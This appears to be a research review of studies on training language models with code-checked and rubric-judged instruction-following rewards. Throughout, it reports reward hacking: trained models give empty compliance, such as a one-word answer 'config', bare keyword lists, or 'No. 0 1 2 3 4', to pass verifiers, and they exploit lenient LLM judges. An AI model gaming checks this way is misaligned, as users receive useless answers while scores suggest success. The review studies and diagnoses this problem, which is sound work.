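The team also trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which had never learned to act as an assistant, directly on constraints. It scored 53.7 on IFBench, well above the trained Tülu model, but 1.1 on AlpacaEval. There is no earlier AlpacaEval score to compare with, so this is not evidence of a decline, but it does show that a model can score above 50 on IFBench while being nearly useless for ordinary requests.

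The team then tested answer quality on the constrained prompts. They took each model's answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts, deleted the constraint from the prompt, and asked GPT-4.1 to rate from 1 to 10 how well the answer met the rest of the request. On both benchmarks, the judge gave higher ratings to the model from before the training. Deleting the constraint separates quality from compliance, but the judge may then give a lower rating to an answer for odd writing that the user asked for.

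The flower-shop answer made up only of bold keywords came from this line of research. Its prompt also required at least six highlighted passages, so repeating the keywords in bold satisfied every constraint. A correct solution takes only a few lines (lower the price by 15 yuan, for a daily profit of 1,250), so the length constraint strongly encouraged padding. Pyatkin and colleagues do not report how often such answers occurred.

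### Five more training runs

In a larger study published in October 2026, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues trained models in five settings. Four used the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without "thinking" (writing out reasoning before the answer). The fifth used the same DPO version of Tülu 3 as the earlier study. The training set was the 95,373 prompts that Pyatkin and colleagues had released, each with one to five constraints, and the reward was the share of constraints that a response met.

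On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale of 1 to 10, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol with the constraint hidden. Quality fell in all five settings. For the smallest model without thinking, it fell from 3.98 to 2.16, and the average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

Quality fell most on word-level constraints, such as using only words with a prime number of letters or never starting two consecutive words with the same letter. The untrained models had done worst on these, and training improved compliance the most but also made answers much shorter. Answers probably shrank because many of these rules apply to every word or every pair of words, so each additional word is another chance to fail. If each word has a 2% chance of breaking the rule, an answer of 150 words passes about 5% of the time and one of 20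 words about 67%. When the reward only counts passes, writing less is the easiest way to improve. A minimum length encourages padding instead, so how quality suffers depends on the constraint.

Yoon and colleagues also tested the trained models on three benchmarks that use written criteria. One, ComplexBench, reports separate scores for usefulness and factual accuracy, for requirements on meaning, and for format and length.

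| Setting | Usefulness | Meaning | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 51.1 → 40.9 | 53.6 → 47.4 | 50.7 → 50.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, thinking | 54.9 → 50.9 | 60.1 → 57.0 | 51.5 → 55.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.3 → 52.6 | 63.5 → 58.4 | 55.6 → 56.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 63.3 → 62.6 | 67.4 → 66.5 | 57.7 → 63.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 58.9 → 50.0 | 60.8 → 56.4 | 51.4 → 55.4 |

Format and length, which are closest to what the code had rewarded, improved or barely changed. Usefulness and meaning got worse in every setting. The "meaning" column matters for the wider question because it is about constraints, while most of the evidence in both studies is about response quality, or how well an answer serves the request. Serving the request is not quite the same as meeting a fuzzy constraint like "friendly", but both got worse here.

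Thinking seems to help. The two settings with thinking lost less than their counterparts without it, and the 4B model with thinking lost less than one point on each measure. That model also improved on several scores from the other two benchmarks, so fuzzy qualities don't all have to decline.

### What the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the fall with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* a response. The probability that *y* is the right response to the whole prompt is

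*p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*c* | *x*)

The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which response is best. Taking logarithms of the rest, the best response is the one that maximizes

log *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*)

The first term concerns whether the response meets the constraints, and the second concerns how plausible it is as a response to the request alone. A code verifier supplies the first term, but nothing supplies the second. For the solar-panel prompt, a real explanation and the word "sun" repeated 170 times score the same on the first term. They differ enormously on the second, because almost nobody would answer the request by repeating "sun".

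Yoon and colleagues measured the missing term by giving the starting model only the request and calculating the probability it assigned to each token of the trained model's answer. For the smallest Qwen3 model without thinking, the average log-probability per token fell from −1.50 to −5.91, which means the probability of a typical token fell from about 22% to about 0.3%. Training included the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, but its weight of 0.001 was too small to make up for the missing term.

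Probability is an imperfect measure of quality, however. Obeying an odd constraint makes text improbable even when the writer does it well. A sentence whose words start with successive letters of the alphabet is an unlikely reply to almost any request, so probability would fall somewhat even without any harm to quality. Text can also be probable and bad. When the team added a direct bonus for probability, the model wrote long, repetitive answers that were more probable than the originals but scored only 1.91 for quality. The formula correctly identifies what the reward leaves out, but it doesn't reliably measure what users lose as a result.

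### How much of the fall is obedience?

Some constraints make a good answer impossible. Two of IFBench's 58 templates are instructions to ignore the request, one with the words "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests". A model that obeys complies perfectly but gets a very low quality score from the judge because it hasn't answered the request. As training improves compliance with such constraints, measured quality has to fall.

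These two templates can explain only a small part of the 1.55-point fall in average quality. If all templates appear about equally often, these two account for roughly 10 of the 300 prompts. Even if quality on those prompts dropped from 10 to 1, the average would fall by only 0.3 points.

Three of the 29 training templates that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote tell the model to copy text instead of following the request. On those prompts, the reward favors ignoring the user's question, and the habit may spread to other prompts. Neither team reports a run without those templates, so their effect on answer quality is unknown.

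The larger worry is that many constraints, like the alphabet rule, permit an answer but make it worse. Yoon and colleagues therefore divided the prompts by whether the model passed the check before and after training. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points where a failure had become a pass. Some of that drop may be unavoidable when a model obeys a hard constraint. But quality also fell by 1.26 points where the model had passed both times. The untrained model had already met the constraint on these prompts, so the constraint cannot have required the worse answer.

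One such prompt asked for an explanation of a short Python function without using any word more than five times. The untrained model explained it in three sentences, passed the check and scored 7 for quality. The trained model's whole answer was the word "config", which also passed but scored 1. This is empty compliance, because a limit on repetition is presumably meant to make an explanation read better, and the answer explains nothing.

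There are similar cases among the prompts that went from failing to passing. In one, a user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The untrained model wrote the definitions without the marks, while the trained model wrote the marks and the four terms but no definitions. A model that the same team trained with a modified reward put the marks in front of full definitions and scored 6, so the constraint didn't prevent a proper answer.

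That modified reward, which the team designed to protect quality, also gives a rough idea of how much quality has to fall for a model to learn to pass the checks. With it, quality fell by only 0.28 points on prompts where the model went from failing to passing, and stayed level on prompts it had already passed. The comparison isn't exact, because this model learned to pass fewer prompts than the one trained with the ordinary reward, and those may have been the easier ones. Still, most of the 2.05-point loss under the ordinary reward looks avoidable.

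Quality must also have fallen on the prompts where the trained models still failed the check, about 55% of the total, because the other groups are too small to account for the whole average decline. The published averages imply a drop of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points on these prompts, depending on how many others went from passing to failing. Some of these answers may be failed attempts to meet the constraint, so they are weaker evidence than the prompts that passed both before and after training.

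The prompts that passed both times are not conclusive on their own, because a pass before training may have been luck and shorter answers pass more reliably. The reward therefore favors "config" over the three-sentence explanation, which was more likely to fail even though both passed this time. A user who cared only about never breaking the rule might accept some loss of detail for that reliability, but few users would accept losing the explanation itself. The results on these prompts and on AlpacaEval, where no constraint was present, are together good evidence of a real trade-off in these models.

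### The judges are models too

Every quality score in these comparisons comes from a language model, and neither team had people rate the answers. Wen, Niu and colleagues write in *IF-RewardBench*, a benchmark for judge models, that the reliability of such judges in instruction following "remains underexplored".

The most obvious risk is that some of the measured decline may reflect a preference for longer answers. Judges tend to have this preference, and training made the answers shorter. The rating prompt also covers depth and creativity, which are hard to show in a short answer. Length is unlikely to explain most of the decline, because the repetitive answers from the probability bonus averaged 1,677 tokens, more than three times the length of the originals, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated them lower than the short ones.

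Another flaw in the rating prompt, which both teams used, is that it includes an instruction to consider how well the response conforms to the constraints, even though the researchers had removed them. A judge might guess what they were. This would add noise to the scores both before and after training, but there is no obvious reason it would make the trained models score worse.

At least the judge did not supply the training reward. But the two studies are not fully independent, because they share an author, a starting model, a rating prompt and most of their training constraints. All the models had eight billion parameters or fewer, so much larger models may not show the same losses.

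### Released models

Yoon and colleagues also studied a full training recipe using Olmo 3, whose developers publish the model from every stage. They compared three pairs of models, each made up of a model after DPO and the same model after the RLVR stage that followed. In all three pairs, the RLVR model satisfied more of IFBench's constraints but gave lower-quality answers. Its answers were also less probable given the request alone, as in the controlled experiments.

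These pairs are more relevant to the practical question than the controlled experiments, because Olmo 3's training also included chat prompts with judged rewards. Evidently, including those chat prompts did not fully protect answer quality on the constrained prompts.

The Olmo 3 pairs show a trade-off across the whole RLVR stage, but they don't show that the code checks for constraints caused it. RLVR also trained the models on mathematics and programming, and either could have made their prose terser or less helpful. Isolating the effect of the constraints would require a second training run that left them out and kept everything else the same.

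Scores for different companies' models are also only suggestive, because the models differ in many ways besides their use of code checks. In the comparison published with *Olmo 3*, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B leads on IFBench by more than ten points but scores 69.1 on AlpacaEval, behind three Qwen models that score between 75.6 and 81.9. Gemma 3 27B breaks the pattern because it scores low on IFBench (31.3) and also slightly below Olmo on AlpacaEval (65.5).

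Yoon and colleagues compared leading commercial and open models more carefully. Each model answered the IFBench requests twice, once with the constraint and once without. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well each answer served the request, and the team averaged their ratings. Every model scored high without the constraints and lower with them, and scores tended to drop most for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

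The most extreme example came from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without a constraint, it answered one request with a full explanation that scored 9.33. When the same request also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. The reply passed the check because it contained five numbers. The model could easily have written an explanation with five numbers in it, so this too is empty compliance. Yoon and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the problem, and it doesn't show how often the model does this.

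Asking each model the same question twice rules out the explanation that models with high IFBench scores are simply bad at answering, but it does not show that code-based rewards made them neglect the request. Part of the pattern would appear without such training, because a model that tends to ignore awkward constraints keeps its quality and fails the checks, while one that tries to obey them loses some quality and passes. Yoon and colleagues point out that models whose developers used reinforcement learning for instruction following, including Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek-V4, tend to combine high compliance with low quality. That fits their explanation, but it is a correlation among a small number of models that differ in size, data and every other part of their training. The comparison also has no measurements from before training, so it can't place these models in any of the three degrees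 of a shift.

### Pressure from public rankings

Developers have a reason to care about these checks beyond what users want. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, added IFBench to its main index in August 2025. It scores IFBench by running the official verifiers, so a model gets full credit for "config". According to Yoon and colleagues, several developers also report only IFBench's compliance score as their measure of instruction following.

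IFBench scores had a small effect on the overall ranking, but one that could matter when models were close. According to labindex, a site that catalogs benchmarks, IFBench made up 6.25% of the index in the version that ran from January to June 2026. In May, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026), which created IFBench, reported that the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6% on it, while Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 was still near the top of the overall index with 57 points, tied with two rivals and three points behind GPT-5.5. Matching Grok's IFBench score would have added about 1.5 to 1.8 points, enough to break the tie but not to take first place.

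Such a gain would probably have required deliberate training. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that complex instruction following rarely improves as a byproduct of work on coding or tool use, where most laboratories focus. Scores cluster by company and do not match the order of the broader index, as one would expect if only some developers train for this skill. Public training prompts and free verifiers make the training cheap. Using them would raise a company's compliance score, and the ranking would not show any loss of quality.

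The ranking gives companies an incentive to train for what it measures, like a teacher whose school publishes only the test results. But none of these sources shows that a company changed its training because of the ranking. Claude's lower scores are also open to interpretation, since they could reflect weaker control over details or a preference for answering the question when a constraint gets in the way.

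The incentive has also weakened. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench from the index in June 2026, in a revision that gave more weight to agentic tasks. It still runs the benchmark on new models and publishes a separate table, *IFBench Benchmark*, which Grok 4.3 led in November with 83.3%. The table lists each model's compliance, cost, speed and number of tokens, but not the quality of its answers.

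## Can training on code checks also improve fuzzy requirements?

In *Precision over Diversity*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that models trained only on constraints that code can check also improved on benchmarks that include style and content constraints. If checkable and fuzzy goals competed during training, these models should have become worse at constraints such as a friendly tone. The paper also claims that they beat models trained on a mix of checkable and fuzzy constraints, but its measurements support that claim much less well than they support the improvement.

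### Checkable only, fuzzy only or both

The training prompts came from Peng and colleagues, who built 22,000 of them for VerIF, their method of combining a code check with a judge. For each existing question and answer, a language model listed conditions the answer already met, such as a particular tone, and a script derived a length limit from the answer's length. The researchers added these conditions to the question, so every prompt had at least one reasonable answer.

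The prompts have 6.2 constraints on average. Peng and colleagues found that 22.3% of the constraints concern length or keywords, which code can check, and 77.7% concern format, content or style. Zeng and colleagues treat these figures as shares of the prompts and say their checkable-only run used 22.3% of the data. But an average prompt has about 1.4 checkable constraints and 4.8 fuzzy ones, so most prompts probably contain both kinds. Zeng and colleagues don't explain how they separated them.

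The team trained four models with GRPO, each in three ways: on checkable constraints, on fuzzy constraints, and on both. A response earned a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise, with Qwen3-32B judging the fuzzy ones. The team then tested the models on five benchmarks. IFEval, IFBench and Multi-IF contain only checkable constraints. Multi-IF extends IFEval to several languages and turns of conversation. CFBench and FollowBench contain both kinds of constraint. CFBench has 1,000 prompts drawn from real use, and FollowBench adds constraints to a prompt step by step. Each score is the percentage of prompts on which the model met every constraint.

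| Model | Test | Before | Checkable only | Fuzzy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | CFBench | 44 | 49 | 47 | 51 |
| | Average of five | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CFBench | 57 | 60 | 58 | 60 |
| | Average of five | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | CFBench | 55 | 57 | 56 | 57 |
| | Average of five | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CFBench | 17 | 22 | 22 | 25 |
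| | Average of five | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

Training on checkable constraints alone raised every model's score on every benchmark. In all four models, its average score was also 0.8 to 2.7 points higher than that of training on fuzzy constraints alone. That average favors checkable training, though, because three of the five benchmarks have no fuzzy constraints. On the other two, CFBench and FollowBench, checkable-only training scored higher than fuzzy-only training in the three Qwen models. For Llama, it tied on CFBench and scored slightly lower on FollowBench.

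The results don't support the abstract's claim that checkable-only training "consistently" beats mixed training. The mix has the higher average in two of the four models. On CFBench it leads in two and ties in two, and on FollowBench the difference is never more than 0.13 points. The paper is more accurate elsewhere, where it describes the two as "on par". The mix's leads on CFBench may be due to chance, since a score near 50% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points and the team reports no repeated runs.

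To test whether a mixed reward neglects fuzzy constraints, it is more useful to compare the mix with fuzzy-only training. Adding checkable constraints raised the CFBench score in all four models, by 1 to 4 points, and the FollowBench score in three. If the code checks had made the models neglect fuzzy constraints, these scores would probably have fallen.

A rise on CFBench is still weak evidence that a model has become better at fuzzy constraints. Suppose a prompt asks for a friendly tone and at most 100 words. The model gets the tone right 60% of the time and the length right 70% of the time, independently, so it meets both constraints 42% of the time. If training raises the length rate to 80% and doesn't change the tone rate, the score rises to 48%. The gains of 2 to 5 points from checkable-only training could come entirely from the checkable constraints in CFBench, and Zeng and colleagues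 don't report separate scores for the fuzzy ones. However, a large decline in fuzzy performance would have lowered the score. If the tone rate had dropped to 50%, the score would have fallen to 40% even with the better length rate.

### How often does the judge miss a violation?

Zeng and colleagues attribute the weaker results of fuzzy-only training to the judge, Qwen3-32B. They had three experts label responses to 200 prompts, half with checkable constraints and half with fuzzy ones, and compared the labels with the verifiers' results. The judge detected only 20.9% of the responses that broke fuzzy constraints. It detected 30.6% of those that broke checkable constraints, while code detected 81.2%.

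The judge's precision on fuzzy constraints, the share of accepted responses that complied, was 74.5%. If the judge rarely rejected a good response, the two figures together imply that about 70% of the responses complied, so accepting every response would have been almost as precise. Code had a precision of 96.0%.

Much of the judge's weakness came from how the team used it. In training, it received all of a prompt's constraints at once. When given them one at a time, it caught 54.7% of the fuzzy violations instead of 20.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, caught 63.8% with all the constraints together and 74.5% one at a time. Checking each constraint separately takes more compute. The 20.9% rate is not inherent to fuzzy constraints, and it is imprecise because 100 prompts contain few violations.

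The effect of missed violations on GRPO follows from its formula. Suppose half the responses to a prompt comply, the verifier accepts all of those, and it also accepts a share *m* of the violations. A compliant response then earns 1, a violating one earns *m* on average, and the gap between their average advantages in a large group is

gap = 2 × √((1 − *m*) / (1 + *m*))

| Verifier | Violations accepted | Gap in advantage |
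|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 2.00 |
| Code | 18.8% | 1.65 |
| Qwen3-32B, one constraint at a time | 45.3% | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-32B, all constraints at once | 79.1% | 0.68 |

The judge's training signal was therefore about 40% as strong as the code's, and asking the judge about each constraint separately would have nearly doubled its strength.

Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by training on checkable constraints and, with probability *p*, replacing the reward with 1 whether or not the response had passed. Up to 10% noise did no harm, which fits the formula, in which 10% noise shrinks the gap only from 2.00 to 1.81. More noise lowered the scores. They then estimated how noisy the fuzzy-only and mixed rewards had been and compared each with a checkable-only run at the same noise level. On IFEval the scores differed by less than half a point, so judge error alone could explain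 why fuzzy-only training did worse there.

However, IFEval has no fuzzy constraints. CFBench does, but the paper contradicts itself about the results. It states that the checkable-only model clearly outperforms the others at equal noise, then concludes that noisy checkable-only training generalizes as poorly as fuzzy-only training. The test also used only random errors, so it doesn't cover systematic errors, which a model can learn to exploit.

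The team thinks its fuzzy-only model exploited the judge, because that model's training reward was about 4% higher than the checkable-only model's while its test performance was 2% lower. But the two rewards cover different constraints, and a judge that misses most violations would give high rewards even to a model that had not learned to exploit it.

The evidence is also limited because some experiments leave out fuzzy constraints. *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026), for example, excludes them because even the best judge models are often unreliable.

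### A general skill?

Zeng and colleagues suggest that training on checkable constraints teaches a model how to follow instructions in general. Their evidence is a change in attention weights, which control how much each earlier token contributes to the model's processing of the current one. On IFEval prompts, the checkable-only model gave less weight than the starting model to the constraints and more to the rest of the request. The fuzzy-only model changed in the opposite direction. The researchers interpret this to mean that the checkable-only model had learned the skill, so it needed less attention on the constraints and could put more on the rest of the request.

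Attention weights are weak evidence for this because they show where information can flow from, but not what the model does with it. Less attention to a constraint could also mean that the model neglects it. The team didn't test whether altering the attention changed the scores, and it acknowledges that its analysis is only a qualitative proxy and that it has no definitive measure of the supposed skill. If the interpretation is right, the checkable-only model should also answer requests better, but the paper doesn't report ratings of that model's answers.

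### At most one fuzzy constraint per prompt

The team's remedy keeps some fuzzy constraints. The team first runs a short trial of the training and removes every prompt on which no response earned a reward. It then limits each remaining prompt to one fuzzy constraint, because the judge makes more mistakes when checking several.

Filtering the prompts and limiting fuzzy constraints raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 57.26 with the ordinary mix to 64.79, and its CFBench score from 51 to 57. Most of the improvement came from the filter, which brought the average to 62.73 by itself, while the limit added only about 2 points. The filter may also help by removing prompts that give GRPO no signal, which is unrelated to judge errors. The paper has no run that applies the filter to checkable constraints alone, so its results don't establish whether keeping one fuzzy constraint is better than keeping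 none.

With the remedy, each training step for the 32-billion-parameter model takes 8.2 minutes, compared with 19.6 for the ordinary mix. The remedy also did no apparent harm to writing. WritingBench scores rose from 5.9 to 6.0 for the smaller model and from 6.1 to 6.4 for the larger. The paper gives no WritingBench scores for the models trained only on checkable constraints, where a decline would be most likely.

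Zeng and colleagues wrongly compare two different versions of Qwen2.5-7B to show that earlier methods damage general abilities. They attribute the difference between a score of 92.1 on the GSM8K mathematics test and 15.3 after IF-RLVR to the training. But the 92.1 is from the version that Qwen's developers had already trained as an assistant, while the 15.3 is from the base version, which Pyatkin and colleagues trained directly on constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the base version's low scores to its lack of other post-training. Their Tülu model lost only 1.1 points.

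### VerIF as a second test of mixing

Peng and colleagues had already compared different rewards on the same prompts and found a clear advantage for mixing them. They started from Tülu 3 SFT, the version of Tülu 3 trained only to imitate example answers. Their judge was QwQ-32B, which caught more violations than Qwen3-32B in Zeng and colleagues' test (33.1% of the fuzzy ones when it checked all the constraints at once).

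| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 32 |
| Code for checkable constraints | 74.7 | 46.0 | 32 |
| Judge for fuzzy constraints | 76.2 | 52.0 | 39 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 41 |
| Code and judge together (VerIF) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 42 |

Rewarding only the code checks did not change the model's CFBench score. Rewarding only the fuzzy constraints raised scores more, even on IFEval, where every constraint is checkable. Skill at following constraints can evidently also transfer from fuzzy constraints to checkable ones, so precise rewards are not the only way to teach it.

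Adding the code check to the judge's fuzzy score raised IFEval, which tests checkable constraints, by 8.3 points and CFBench by 3. The training might improve checkable behavior more than fuzzy behavior, but there is no sign that it trades one for the other. One reason for the lack of a trade-off may be that VerIF's judge gives only 0 or 1, so its scores can vary as much as the code's.

The quality of the judge affected results on both kinds of constraint. When Peng and colleagues replaced QwQ-32B as the judge with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that doesn't reason before answering, the CFBench score fell from 42 to 38 and the IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.9. Code still checked the verifiable constraints, so the worse judge apparently also interfered with learning from the code checks. This supports Zeng and colleagues' emphasis on accurate rewards, but it is as much a reason to improve judges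 as to use fewer fuzzy constraints.

VerIF also improved one of two models' answers to ordinary requests, as measured by AlpacaEval 2. Tülu 3 SFT's score rose from 7.9 to 22.0. The score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, fell from 16.6 to 15.5, although its CFBench score rose from 37 to 44. Peng and colleagues didn't run AlpacaEval on the model trained with code checks alone.

Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a third test on CFBench in *STAIF*. They used their own prompts, in Chinese and English. They first trained models on fuzzy constraints, using pairs of better and worse answers, and then rewarded them for passing code checks. They also tried the code checks without the first stage. Two of the starting models appear in more than one of the three studies, which allows a rough comparison.

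| Starting model | Study | CFBench before | Code checks only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Zeng and colleagues | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hong and colleagues | 44 | 45 | 51 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Hong and colleagues | 29 | 33 | 35 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Peng and colleagues | 32 | 32 | 42 |

Training on code checks alone never lowered the score, and training on both kinds of constraint always gave the best result. However, an earlier version of Peng and colleagues' paper reports different CFBench figures throughout, and in those the code-only model's score fell from 63 to 59.

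### Why do other experiments find a decline?

The results differ partly because CFBench and FollowBench count the constraints a response meets, while the studies that found a decline mostly rated how well the response answered the request. A model can do better on one and worse on the other. Suppose a user asks how solar panels work, in a friendly tone and at most 50 words. "Hi there! Panels turn sunshine into power. Have a sunny day!" meets both constraints but explains almost nothing. None of the three studies with CFBench scores rated how well a model trained only on code checks answered requests, so those models may have had the same problem.

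The difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, because Yoon and colleagues also tested their models on benchmarks that count requirements. They made 45 comparisons, using nine measures from three benchmarks (FollowBench, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench) on each of five models. After training on code checks alone, the models beat their starting versions in only 14 comparisons, four of which were on ComplexBench's measure of format and length.

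Yoon and colleagues' results on FollowBench can be compared directly with those of Zeng and colleagues. The share of prompts on which a model met every constraint rose by 0.5 to 7.6 points in all four of Zeng and colleagues' checkable-only models. It fell by 0.2 to 6.4 points in four of Yoon and colleagues' five models and rose by 1.2 points in the fifth. Both teams rewarded only code checks, so something else about the training must have made the difference.

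The training prompts are a likely cause. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) took Qwen2.5-7B, which had gained 5 points on CFBench in Zeng and colleagues' study, and trained it on the kind of prompts that Yoon and colleagues used. Its IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 43.0, but its score fell from 39.2 to 37.4 on AdvancedIF and from 32.4 to 31.6 on ComplexBench. These declines are small enough to be chance. The median length of its answers also fell, from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390, which is too large a drop to be chance.

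Goldstein and colleagues also trained the model on their own prompts, where a judge checks whether each section of a document contains the required content. The model then gained 0.9 points on AdvancedIF and 0.3 on ComplexBench, and its answers didn't collapse. The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.73 against human labels. So an inaccurate judge can still be useful if it rewards something the code doesn't check.

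Peng and colleagues took their length limits from real answers, so a normal answer can pass naturally. The prompts that led to the declines combine up to five constraints that were not derived from any answer, and these often favor very short or repetitive responses. In the economic model's terms, Peng's limits may make checkable and fuzzy goals support each other, while the other constraints make them compete. No team has trained the same model on each set of constraints separately, with everything else equal, and then rated its answers.

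The amount of training differed too. Peng and colleagues kept the version of each model that scored best on IFEval, usually from the first 200 steps, which is at most 6,400 prompts at 32 per step. Yoon and colleagues trained most of their models on four passes through a much larger dataset, which comes to about 60 times as many prompts. The answers from Goldstein and colleagues' model kept getting shorter as training continued, so a study that stops early may miss a later decline. Testing the CFBench models after much longer training would show whether their gains last.

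The two studies' prompts also differed. In Peng and colleagues' code-only run, the prompts apparently still included requests such as a friendly tone, but meeting them did not affect the reward. A model could learn from this to ignore such requests. Zeng and colleagues describe their checkable-only data as containing no fuzzy constraints, so it would not teach a model to ignore them. This could explain why CFBench scores improved in only one of the studies, but the starting models and reward rules also differed, and neither team tested this explanation.

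Models that think before answering also improved more often across Yoon and colleagues' full set of 45 comparisons. They beat their starting versions in 9 of 18 comparisons, while the other models did so in 5 of 27. Six of the nine came from the larger thinking model. A model that can plan may find a way to satisfy an awkward constraint and still answer the question, while one that writes immediately may have to choose between them. Thinking isn't necessary for improvement, though, because Qwen2.5-7B doesn't think before answering and still gained on both CFBench and FollowBench in Zeng and colleagues' study.

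Whether a requirement is checkable doesn't fully predict whether performance on it declines, either. ComplexBench scores for word-usage requirements, which resemble many of the constraints that Yoon and colleagues rewarded, fell in all five models, by 1.1 to 7.8 points. The models evidently learned some rules about words without becoming more reliable with word usage in general. Very short answers may again be the reason, since they leave little room for anything else the user asked for.

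## Does the shift disappear when a judge grades a written rubric instead?

In the experiments where answers got worse, code supplied the whole reward. The cause could be the use of code, or it could be that the verifier checks a list of separate requirements and ignores everything else about the answer. A rubric also reduces an answer to such a list, but an LLM judge does the checking instead of a program. If answers also get worse when training rewards a rubric, then rewarding only the listed requirements must be part of the cause.

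In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubrics without any code checks. The trained models' answers met more of the criteria, but strong judges who compared answers without seeing the rubric usually preferred the original model's.

### A weak judge and a strong one

The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge model marked as met. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

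A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses but had no influence on training. On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

To follow the judges' errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate:

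exploitation rate = (Σ *w*·*n*·*r*) / (Σ *w*·*n*)

Here *w* is a criterion's weight. The value of *n* is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not do so 25 training steps earlier, and *r* is 1 if all three panel models reject it. Suppose the judge begins to credit the solar-panel answers for using words a small child knows, with a weight of 2, and for an imaginative comparison, with a weight of 1. If the whole panel rejects the comparison, the exploitation rate is 1/3. If one panel model accepts it, the rate is zero. (*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a related measure that counts all wrongly credited criteria, not only new ones.)

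With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new credit was for criteria that the whole panel judged unmet. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise as the smaller one when trained with the weak medical judge, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

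The rate can rise even if the model isn't getting better at fooling its judge, because once the model runs out of real improvements, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of any new credit. The strong judge's rate may also include some ordinary disagreement. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-120B matched the verdicts of medical and science experts about as well as the panel models did.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, gives some outside evidence that the judge matters. The original model scored 21.4%. Under the weak judge, the score peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and then fell to 27.7%, while under the strong judge it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Both models improved overall, but the one trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gain. The team also proposes a warning sign, the self-internalization gap, that needs only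 the model's own probabilities.

### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe and sort 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit and the whole panel disagreed. The cases divided fairly evenly into three kinds of error:

- In 36%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. One criterion required an explanation of at least three items, and the judge passed an answer that merely gave several examples.
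- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. For instance, it accepted a recommendation when the criterion also required the reason for it.
- In 29%, the judge matched too loosely, accepting a related idea or just the right general topic. A comparable mistake would be to accept "solar panels get hot in the sun" as a statement that they make electricity.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Each type makes a demanding criterion easier to meet. A criterion that should require an explanation becomes a check for whether the answer mentions the subject, which is much closer to a keyword search.

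### The same graders, with and without the rubric

A better judge reduces these errors, but it can't give credit for qualities the rubric leaves out. To check for this problem, the team compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models graded the answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

The graders preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities without using the rubric.

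| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and this trade-off appeared even though the reward contained no code and the judge applied the criteria fairly accurately. In science, training with the strong judge also lowered overall quality, but by much less.

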